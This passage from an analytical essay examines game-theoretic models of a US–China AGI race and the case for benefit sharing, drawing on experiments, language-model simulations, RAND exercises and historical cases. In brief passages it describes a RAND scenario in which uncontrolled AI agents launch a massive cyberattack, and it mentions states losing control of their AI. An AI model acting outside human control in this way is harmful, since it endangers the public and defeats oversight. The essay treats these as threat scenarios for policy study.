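From these rules it is possible to work out what a player expects if both make one choice and keep to it:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | It alone is unsafe | Its rival alone is unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, rushing is the dominant strategy, and both players do slightly better if both rush. The other two rows are coordination games. Against a rival that always stays safe, a player can win with just one unsafe round out of nine, which carries only a 10% chance of a setback even in the riskiest version. So caution can last only if players respond to an unsafe move with one of their own.

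An evolutionary version of the theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population, predicts that players will choose unsafe development 99% of the time at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle risk and 2% at the highest. Human players chose it 56% of the time over the first five rounds, across all conditions. Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare the middle and highest risks, where the theory predicts a steep drop, but they found no clear difference. At each level of risk, individual players ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe.

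The laboratory evidence contradicts a prediction most clearly here, although the table makes the result less surprising. At both of the higher risks, the game is a coordination game, so a player who expects the rival to rush has a reason to rush too.

Players' round-to-round behavior fits the theory better. In Pham and colleagues' analysis, the rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's next move, with 48% of the total predictive weight. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, much as weak teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. These findings come from exploratory analysis, and players' positions were not randomly assigned. Players who like risk will tend to be ahead because of it, so it is hard to tell cause from effect.

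The game provides limited evidence about states. The setback hits only the winner, so the experiment does not test how people react to a catastrophe that both sides would share. It also does not test benefit sharing, because the loser gets no part of the prize.

### Language models in the same race

Language models are much cheaper than human subjects, and researchers can run them through a race hundreds of times. Pham and colleagues compared 340 human players with seven models, using 60 playing records from each model. Under the same rules and risks, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

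The five models in the statistical comparison also reacted to risk in different ways, and no single curve fits them all. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model tested separately, never chose unsafe development at any of the three risk levels when the prompt described a technology race. When the prompt presented the same rules through other stories, the model chose unsafe development up to a third of the time.

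GPT-5.4-nano comes within two percentage points of the human average, but that average hides how much people differed. Human play was sorted into four styles: 39% of people started cautiously, 50% started aggressively or copied their rival, and the rest fell into two smaller groups. GPT-5-nano fell into the cautious group 99% of the time. A government's advisers may disagree as widely as the people in the experiment did, and a model that gives nearly the same answer every time doesn't reproduce that disagreement.

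It is also unclear how well language models understand the games they play. In one audit, Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly in only 22% of tests and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 17%. The audit covered only this model, and larger ones may well do better. But if a model cannot calculate expected payoffs, its choices are not evidence that players respond to incentives.

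Small changes in presentation also mattered. Adding a card with the arithmetic worked out for each decision raised the unsafe rate from 52% to 61%, though the margins of error overlap. Another test replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and the story around the game changed behaviour only when P meant safe. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it chose unsafe development 6% of the time if the prompt gave it a cautious executive and 63% of the time if the executive liked risk.

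A researcher could therefore get almost any rate of restraint by choosing the language model and the prompt. These simulations are useful for finding mistakes in an experiment's design before people take part, but they are weak evidence about what Beijing or Washington would do. Pham and colleagues limit their findings to the models and prompts they tested.

### Officials around a table

RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises give participants a crisis to respond to instead of a set of payoffs. Ten to 16 people with relevant experience spend two hours advising the American president, usually playing the National Security Council's senior members. Each exercise has only two turns, and participants need no preparation.

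*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario closest to the models. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. A leading American company then claims to have reached it already and asks for government support. Participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured countering Chinese progress or speeding up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

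In the terms of the model by Roussel and colleagues, the first group had in mind a high winner's advantage, and the last group a high cost of catastrophe. The exercise suggests that these two quantities shape the argument inside a government, which is some support for building models around them. It is weaker evidence that the beliefs cause the policy preferences, because RAND did not assign the beliefs at random, and somebody who already favours a hard line towards China may adopt whichever view of AGI justifies it. All the participants also played the American side. Because no Chinese team could refuse an offer, retaliate or stop its own programme, the exercise shows the participants' preferences but can't show what equilibrium the two sides would reach.

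These players came closest to a joint project when they reached an understanding with China. The findings do not include a division of the gains, so they cannot show whether a 30% share would have won over anyone who feared losing.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran four exercises that bear on the threat of retaliation. Each opens with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, later traced to AI agents that nobody controls. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. This fits Mueller's warning that threats work poorly against a hidden attacker. It also points to a danger that the strike rule leaves out, since a victim acting in haste might retaliate against an innocent state.

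RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China stirs up unrest in the United States and then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players, again on the American side, struggled to establish who was responsible in time to act. Because the attack was scripted, the games show how Americans might respond to a strike but not how likely China would be to order one.

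RAND has built another game, Breakwater, to study that decision. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes how the game is used to study when competitors would turn to cyberattack or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they accept, and what makes the competition more stable. These are close to the quantities in the strike rule. RAND offers initial observations and hypotheses from the early plays, which can improve a model's assumptions but cannot be used to estimate the probability of an attack. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes an earlier game on the broader question of how national leaders might handle AGI under economic and military pressure.

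Exercises like these could test the effect of benefit sharing without much extra work. The organisers would put every group through the same crisis, make a credible offer of a share to half of them, and compare how many in each half chose to attack. They would need many more than six runs. RAND plans to look for trends only after it has run a scenario often enough.

### The historical record

Historians and political scientists have studied shifts in power for decades, but testing the models also requires knowing how much leaders valued the future, which is hard to observe. Bearce, Floros and McKibben (2009) tried to infer it from economic growth, distant elections and shared membership of international organisations. Tingley doubts that such measures isolate patience from other factors. A leader's attitude can also change. Bismarck once held that no government that thought war inevitable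 would let the enemy choose when it began, but he later compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death".

The length of wars is a better test of the claim that private information is the main cause of war. If it were, fighting should soon reveal who was stronger, and the sides should settle. But McBride and Skaperdas, citing Collier and colleagues, note that civil wars since 1945 have lasted more than seven years on average. The First World War continued even after the stalemate in the trenches had removed many illusions about a quick victory. McBride and Skaperdas take this as a sign that each side hoped for lasting dominance and could not trust a settlement. They think commitment problems add to the private-information explanation rather than replace it. Long wars are also a biased sample, because it excludes the disputes that states settled early.

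There are no historical cases of AGI to test the models against. Burdette and Demelash reason from three scenarios when they judge that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. The nearest precedent is evidence against this judgment. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. However, a single case proves little, and the United States had few atomic bombs at first.

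Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest parallel to a strike on a rival's data centres. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in an air strike in 1981, but inspectors found an extensive Iraqi weapons programme ten years later. In the strike rule, this counts as a delay rather than permanent denial. A laggard that estimated its chance of success from past strikes would probably overestimate it, because governments attack when they expect to succeed and the record therefore leaves out targets that planners considered hopeless.

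Selection distorts the evidence on sharing even more, because leaders tend to make offers to the rivals they fear. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 dangerous rivals would each attack with probability 20%, and 80 harmless ones with probability 2%. The leader offers a share only to the dangerous ones, which halves their probability of attacking to 10%. States with a share would still attack five times as often as states without one, even though the offer worked. The same problem affects the research that Stafford and Trager cite, in which countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek the bomb. Some of them may have asked for help because they already wanted one.

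There are also too few cases to solve this with statistics. If a guaranteed share cut the risk of attack from 10% to 5%, a researcher would need more than 400 rivalries with a guaranteed share and more than 400 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The European Coal and Steel Community is the most encouraging precedent among Chadefaux's cases, because France and Germany have not fought since they founded it. But American troops also stayed in West Germany and both countries feared the Soviet Union, so the Community's effect cannot be isolated. Coal and steel were also not a decisive technology that one side was about to monopolise.

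### Which predictions have support

The evidence is strongest for the predictions that are easiest to put in a laboratory:

| Prediction | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A more valuable future causes conflict when power is shifting | Tingley: refusals rise from 51% to 63% | Supported in direction, but not in level |
| A more valuable future causes conflict when the loser is out for good | McBride and Skaperdas: settlements fall from 51% to 8% | Supported |
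| Racers become careful once the private risk is high enough | Domingos and Han: no clear difference between risks of 60% and 90% | Contradicted over that range |
| Belief in a first-mover advantage favours aggressive policy | Predd and colleagues: six exercises | Suggestive |
| A state with a monopoly on AGI is the likelier attacker | No direct case | Untested |
| A guaranteed share in a rival's decisive technology prevents an attack | No direct case | Untested |

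The last row matters most for benefit sharing, but none of these experiments, exercises or cases provides evidence to fill it. The students in Tingley's experiment could not promise each other anything beyond the current round. McBride and Skaperdas guaranteed a settlement but fixed it at an equal split and made both sides keep paying for arms. Neither experiment varied the size of a promised share or the chance of receiving it.

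A modest change to Tingley's game would do both. At a 70% chance of another round, B should refuse even the whole first dollar, because it can expect only about 24 cents from each later one. The formula for the smallest sufficient guarantee implies that B should accept the whole first dollar if the computer also guarantees it at least 49 cents of every later dollar. If there is a one in five chance that the computer will ignore the guarantee for good, that minimum rises to 55 cents. The experimenter could then see whether players refuse less often once the guarantee reaches about those amounts. Assigning the guarantee at random would separate its effect from that of the players' character. Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, used random assignment to study how commitment problems affect bargaining.

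An experiment using Domingos and Han's race game could test a loser's share in the same way. If the maximum risk is 60% and players must keep to one choice throughout, giving the loser 22% of the prize makes caution the better choice even against a rival that rushes. This assumes the loser gets its share even when the winner suffers a setback. If the setback destroys the loser's share too, the required share is 55%.

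## Finding the assumptions that change the answer

Nobody has yet tested benefit sharing directly in an experiment, but anyone can test a model by changing its assumptions and seeing which changes reverse its conclusion. Modellers call this *sensitivity analysis*. In the running example, the conclusion to test is that the two states cannot agree on a joint project, because the shares they require add up to 106%.

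### One assumption at a time

Each row below changes a single assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Laggard needs | Leader needs | Together (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 75% | 106% |
| Square-root utility | 9% | 56% | 66% |
| Both states trust the project completely | 24% | 60% | 84% |
| The joint project is no safer than the race | 34% | 84% | 119% |
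| The race's risk of catastrophe is 40% | 22% | 56% | 78% |
| The laggard can strike, with an 80% chance of success at a cost of 0.05 | 41% | 57% | 99% |

Four of the five changes bring the total below 100%, in different ways. Complete trust lowers both demands by the same proportion. Square-root utility cuts the laggard's demand by more than two thirds and the leader's by only a quarter. The threat of a strike raises the laggard's demand and lowers the leader's.

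Any share for the laggard between 24% and 40% would suit both states in the rows for square-root utility, complete trust and a more dangerous race, but a laggard that could strike would refuse them all. No single offer is acceptable in all four cases, so a leader needs to know why a deal is possible before it decides what to offer.

The table is a poor guide to which assumption matters most, because the changes differ in size. It is fairer to ask how far each assumption must move before a deal becomes possible:

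| Assumption | Value in the example | Value at which a deal becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion (γ) | 0 | 0.09 |
| Delivery factor | 0.80 | 0.845 |
| Race's risk of catastrophe | 20% | 24% |
| Joint project's risk of catastrophe | 10% | 5% |
| Cost of racing to each state | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Laggard's chance of winning | 30% | None |

The "no deal" result is fragile because nobody can estimate the risk of catastrophe closely enough to tell 20% from 24%. If utility is linear, the result doesn't depend on the laggard's chance of winning, which is probably what governments argue about most.

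### Two assumptions together

Changing one assumption at a time can mislead when the effect of one depends on another. The next table gives the total that both states require when two kinds of danger vary together.

| | Joint project's risk is 10% | Joint project is as risky as the race |
|---|---|---|
| Race's risk is 20% | 106% | 119% |
| Race's risk is 40% | 78% | 117% |

A more dangerous race lowers the total by 28 points, and a project no safer than the race raises it by 13. With both changes, the total is 117% (bottom right cell). Adding the two effects would give 91%, which would make a deal possible, but they don't add up this way because a dangerous race is a reason to join only if joining avoids the danger. Evidence that advanced AI is hard to control therefore supports a joint project only if the project would control it better than rival programmes would.

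### More than two states

Some assumptions are built into a model's structure, so changing its parameter values can't test them. Abraham and colleagues list eleven features of their game that later work could alter. One is that a second country's acceleration adds nothing to the danger created by the first. In their game with c = 0.3, a country whose rival accelerates expects a payoff of 0.2 from accelerating too and 0 from being careful. If the second acceleration doubled the loss to 0.6, accelerating would yield −0.1, and being careful would be better whatever the rival did.

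The number of players is another item on their list. Suppose that three equal states, A, B and C, trust each other completely and have linear utility. If all three race, each wins with probability one third, and the risk and cost of racing are the same as before. If A stays out while B and C merge, the partners work more carefully. This raises A's chance of winning to 40% and lowers the risk of catastrophe to 12%. The partners share a single racing cost of 0.02. These numbers are again illustrative, and they give the following payoffs:

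| | A | B and C, each |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.247 | 0.247 |
| B and C merge, A races | 0.332 | 0.254 |
| All three join, with equal shares | 0.300 | 0.300 |

A gains 0.032 by staying outside, because its rivals' caution makes it safer and it has better odds of beating them. To join, it would want 37% of the project. But B and C could each make the same threat, and the three demands add up to 111%, so no division keeps all three states in, even though the project is worth 0.90 and the three-way race only 0.74.

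A treaty that takes effect only if everyone signs would not reliably solve this, because once A has refused, B and C do slightly better by going ahead without it, and A knows this. If A's refusal did bring back the three-way race, each state would need just 27% and the total would be 82%. Requiring unanimity also lets every state use its veto to demand more of the surplus. If each state independently has a 90% chance of accepting the terms, the chance that all of them accept is 73% with three states and 35% with ten. A penalty for staying out is more reliable. The equal split would hold if B and C cut off trade worth a little more than 0.032 to A, provided that they lost little by doing so.

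*More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2017) describes a similar problem in models of war. With three states, war can be an equilibrium even without secrets or a commitment problem. Gallop therefore thinks the rule that some agreement always beats fighting holds only because the models study states in pairs.

States may also exclude each other deliberately. Suppose that any two of the three could merge, win for certain and leave the third with nothing. If A and B agree to split the prize equally, C can offer B 60% to change sides, and A can then offer C half. No division is safe from such offers, because some pair always holds less than the whole prize and could gain by merging. The temptation to exclude a state is weaker if a combined programme is only slightly more likely to win than a single one.

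The loser's share also has a different effect with three states. If each loser receives a fraction s of the prize, the gap between winning and losing shrinks by 2s with two states and by 3s with three. With three states, halving the gap therefore takes 17% of the prize for each loser instead of 25%, but the winner gives away a third of the prize instead of a quarter. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which builds on Tan's game and allows any number of participants, gives the leader 1 − S and a follower S. These shares add up to the whole prize, so the formulas suit a leader with one partner. The paper argues that violations are easier to see when there are few laboratories, but that each deal is still costly to set up and verify. Three laboratories could make three two-way deals, and ten could make 45.

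### Who decides for the state

A country may gain from a deal that its leader would rather refuse. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) measure this difference in interests with *political bias*, the leader's share of the gains from war divided by their share of the wealth at risk. An unbiased leader has a bias of 1. Glory, power or a share of the spoils raises the bias, and the fear of losing office after a defeat lowers it.

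In one of their examples, two countries each have 100 units of wealth and an equal chance of winning a war. War costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country therefore loses 10 on average, and an unbiased head of government would pay up to 10 for peace. One with a bias of B multiplies the expected gain of 20 by B and compares it with an expected loss of 30, so they prefer war if B is above 1.5. The payment that would change their mind is (20B − 30)/B:

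| Bias | Payment needed for peace | Result against an unbiased rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Peace |
| 2 | 5 | The rival pays |
| 3 | 10 | The rival just agrees to pay |
| 4 | 12.5 | War |

If both heads of government have a bias of 3, each expects to gain from war and neither will pay the other, so no transfer can prevent the war.

Jackson and Morelli assume that the decision-maker takes the same cut of a payment as of the spoils of war. In the case of AI, this makes a deal look easier to reach than it is, since a dividend brings none of the prestige of being first. If a decision-maker with a bias of 3 valued payments no more than the country does, the payment needed to keep the peace would be 30 instead of 10. The running example is just as sensitive to this assumption. If both states trust the project completely, but the leading state's head of government values winning the race 1.5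 times as much as the same resources from the project, the share that the leading state requires rises from 60% to 91% and the deal fails. Any factor above about 1.25 prevents the deal.

Voters may even want a biased leader, because a hard-liner extracts payments. Jackson and Morelli find that when transfers are possible and countries choose their own leaders, at least one country chooses a biased leader. This can lead to war if the stakes rise afterwards. If the winner of the war would take 60 instead of 40, an unbiased rival will still buy off a leader with a bias of 2, but not one with a bias of 3. By choosing a bias of 3 over 2, a country collects 10 instead of 5 when the stakes are low (40), but gets a war when they are high (60). This is worthwhile if the chance of low stakes is above 80%. An offer to share benefits could therefore help bring hard-liners to power and occasionally cause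 the conflict it was meant to prevent.

### Firms with interests of their own

Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct the pace of AI development, and they leave out firms' tactics. But firms can speed up without a government order. The study mentions that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, pushed its AI team towards 60-hour weeks to win the race.

A firm could block a deal that benefits its country. For example, suppose both states trust the joint project and the leader receives 65% of it, which is worth 0.585 compared with 0.54 from the race. Suppose also that the leading state's main AI company would keep 20% of the national gains from winning the race but only 5% of those from the project, and that the government pays for the race.

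| | Race | Joint project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 0.112 | 0.029 | −0.083 |
| The rest of the country | 0.428 | 0.556 | +0.128 |
| The whole country | 0.540 | 0.585 | +0.045 |

The company would spend up to 0.083 on lobbying against the project, almost twice what the country as a whole would gain from it. The rest of the country could compensate the company in full and still be better off. An agreement between the two states may therefore depend on a domestic agreement to compensate the company.

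Firms also shape what governments believe about the race. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI has opposed some rules, including rules on copyrighted material, by arguing that they would harm America's prospects against China. Warning that the rival is close may help a company avoid regulation, but it also weakens the case for refusing a deal. If the leader's government put its chance of winning at 60% rather than 70%, it would accept as little as 51% of a trusted project, instead of requiring 60%.

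A treaty between governments does little for safety if their companies keep racing each other. In that case, the relevant row of the first table is the one where the joint project is no safer than the race.

### If winning is not decisive

In the running example, one contest decides everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough to dominate the world. If AI improves in steps, a state at level 30 might overpower a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, so dominance would require a large lead. They give several reasons why such a lead is hard to build:

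- Returns to computing power and data may diminish, which makes catching up easier than moving ahead.
- Rivals can train their own systems on a leading model's answers, or steal the model. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level would stop the most capable state hackers, AI companies are at about level two or three.
- A rival that sees itself falling behind can sabotage the leader.
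- A state that loses control of its AI has no advantage to use.

Rendall and colleagues also cite analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. The main counterargument is that AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one before rivals could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility but reply that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result.

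They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but their payoffs support this only in a narrow sense. A state gets 3 if both hold back, 3 if it alone races, 1 if both race and 0 if its rival alone races. Racing is then as good as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, so a state with any doubt about its rival's restraint should still expect to do better by racing. If racing alone were worth 2, a state would hold back when it was at least 50% confident that its rival would too. Doubts about a decisive prize therefore justify restraint only if they make racing alone worse than mutual restraint.

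In the running example, a prize that arrives gradually can be represented as several equal contests, each of which the laggard wins with probability 0.3. A catastrophe still destroys everything. With linear utility nothing changes, because the expected gains are the same. With square-root utility, the states require:

| Number of contests | Laggard needs | Leader needs | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
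| 1 | 9.3% | 56.3% | 65.6% |
| 2 | 16.2% | 71.7% | 87.9% |
| 3 | 20.8% | 76.5% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 24.1% | 78.3% | 102.4% |
| Very many | 33.7% | 81.3% | 115.1% |

With many contests, a laggard is almost sure to win some of them, so it needs the joint project less as insurance. With four contests, square-root utility no longer makes a deal possible. If several states can win at once because each benefits from the others' discoveries, racing becomes better for all of them and the joint project becomes even harder to agree on.

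A gradual race also gives states less reason to attack. A strike with an 80% chance of success and a cost of 0.05 is not worthwhile if it restores even odds in only one of three contests. Promises to share also become easier to enforce, because a winner that breaks one still has to deal with the loser in the next contest. These advantages depend on the contests being independent. If winning an early contest makes a state much more likely to win the rest, the race is again close to a single decisive contest.

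### A checklist for reading a model

These questions can be put to any model of the race:

1. What does the loser get? Check whether the loser's payoff is zero, arrives automatically or has to be handed over by the winner, and whether the loser can try again. Check too what the number contains. The winner's advantage in the game by Roussel and colleagues combines hostility, spillovers and the speed at which victory brings military power, and a benefit-sharing agreement would not affect all three equally.

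2. Who pays? Add up the payoffs of the winner and the losers. If the total rises with the loser's share, the benefit is a spillover. Payment can also run from the laggard to the leader. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of enforcing AI agreements through hardware, finds that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join an equal treaty, and that the laggard could offer concessions if it would not. In the running example with complete trust, the laggard would have to concede ten percentage points from an equal split.

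3. What happens after a strike? Many models, including those by Abraham and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues, do not allow one. Where a model does, check whether the victim can rebuild or retaliate, and who else gains. If one of three equal states disabled another, the third would gain as much as the attacker without paying for the attack, so each might wait for the other to act.

4. Who enforces the deal? Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased countries can always avoid war through payments if the recipient can commit itself to peace. Without that commitment, a larger payment can be worse than a smaller one. In one of their examples, a payment of 8 to a biased rival keeps the peace while a payment of 10 does not, because the larger sum raises the rival's chance of winning to 75%.

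5. Who knows what? Abraham and colleagues distinguish between states that have different information and states that read the same information differently. Inspection can help the first kind but may not help the second. With complete trust in the joint project, the running example allows a deal as long as the two states' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than about 117%.
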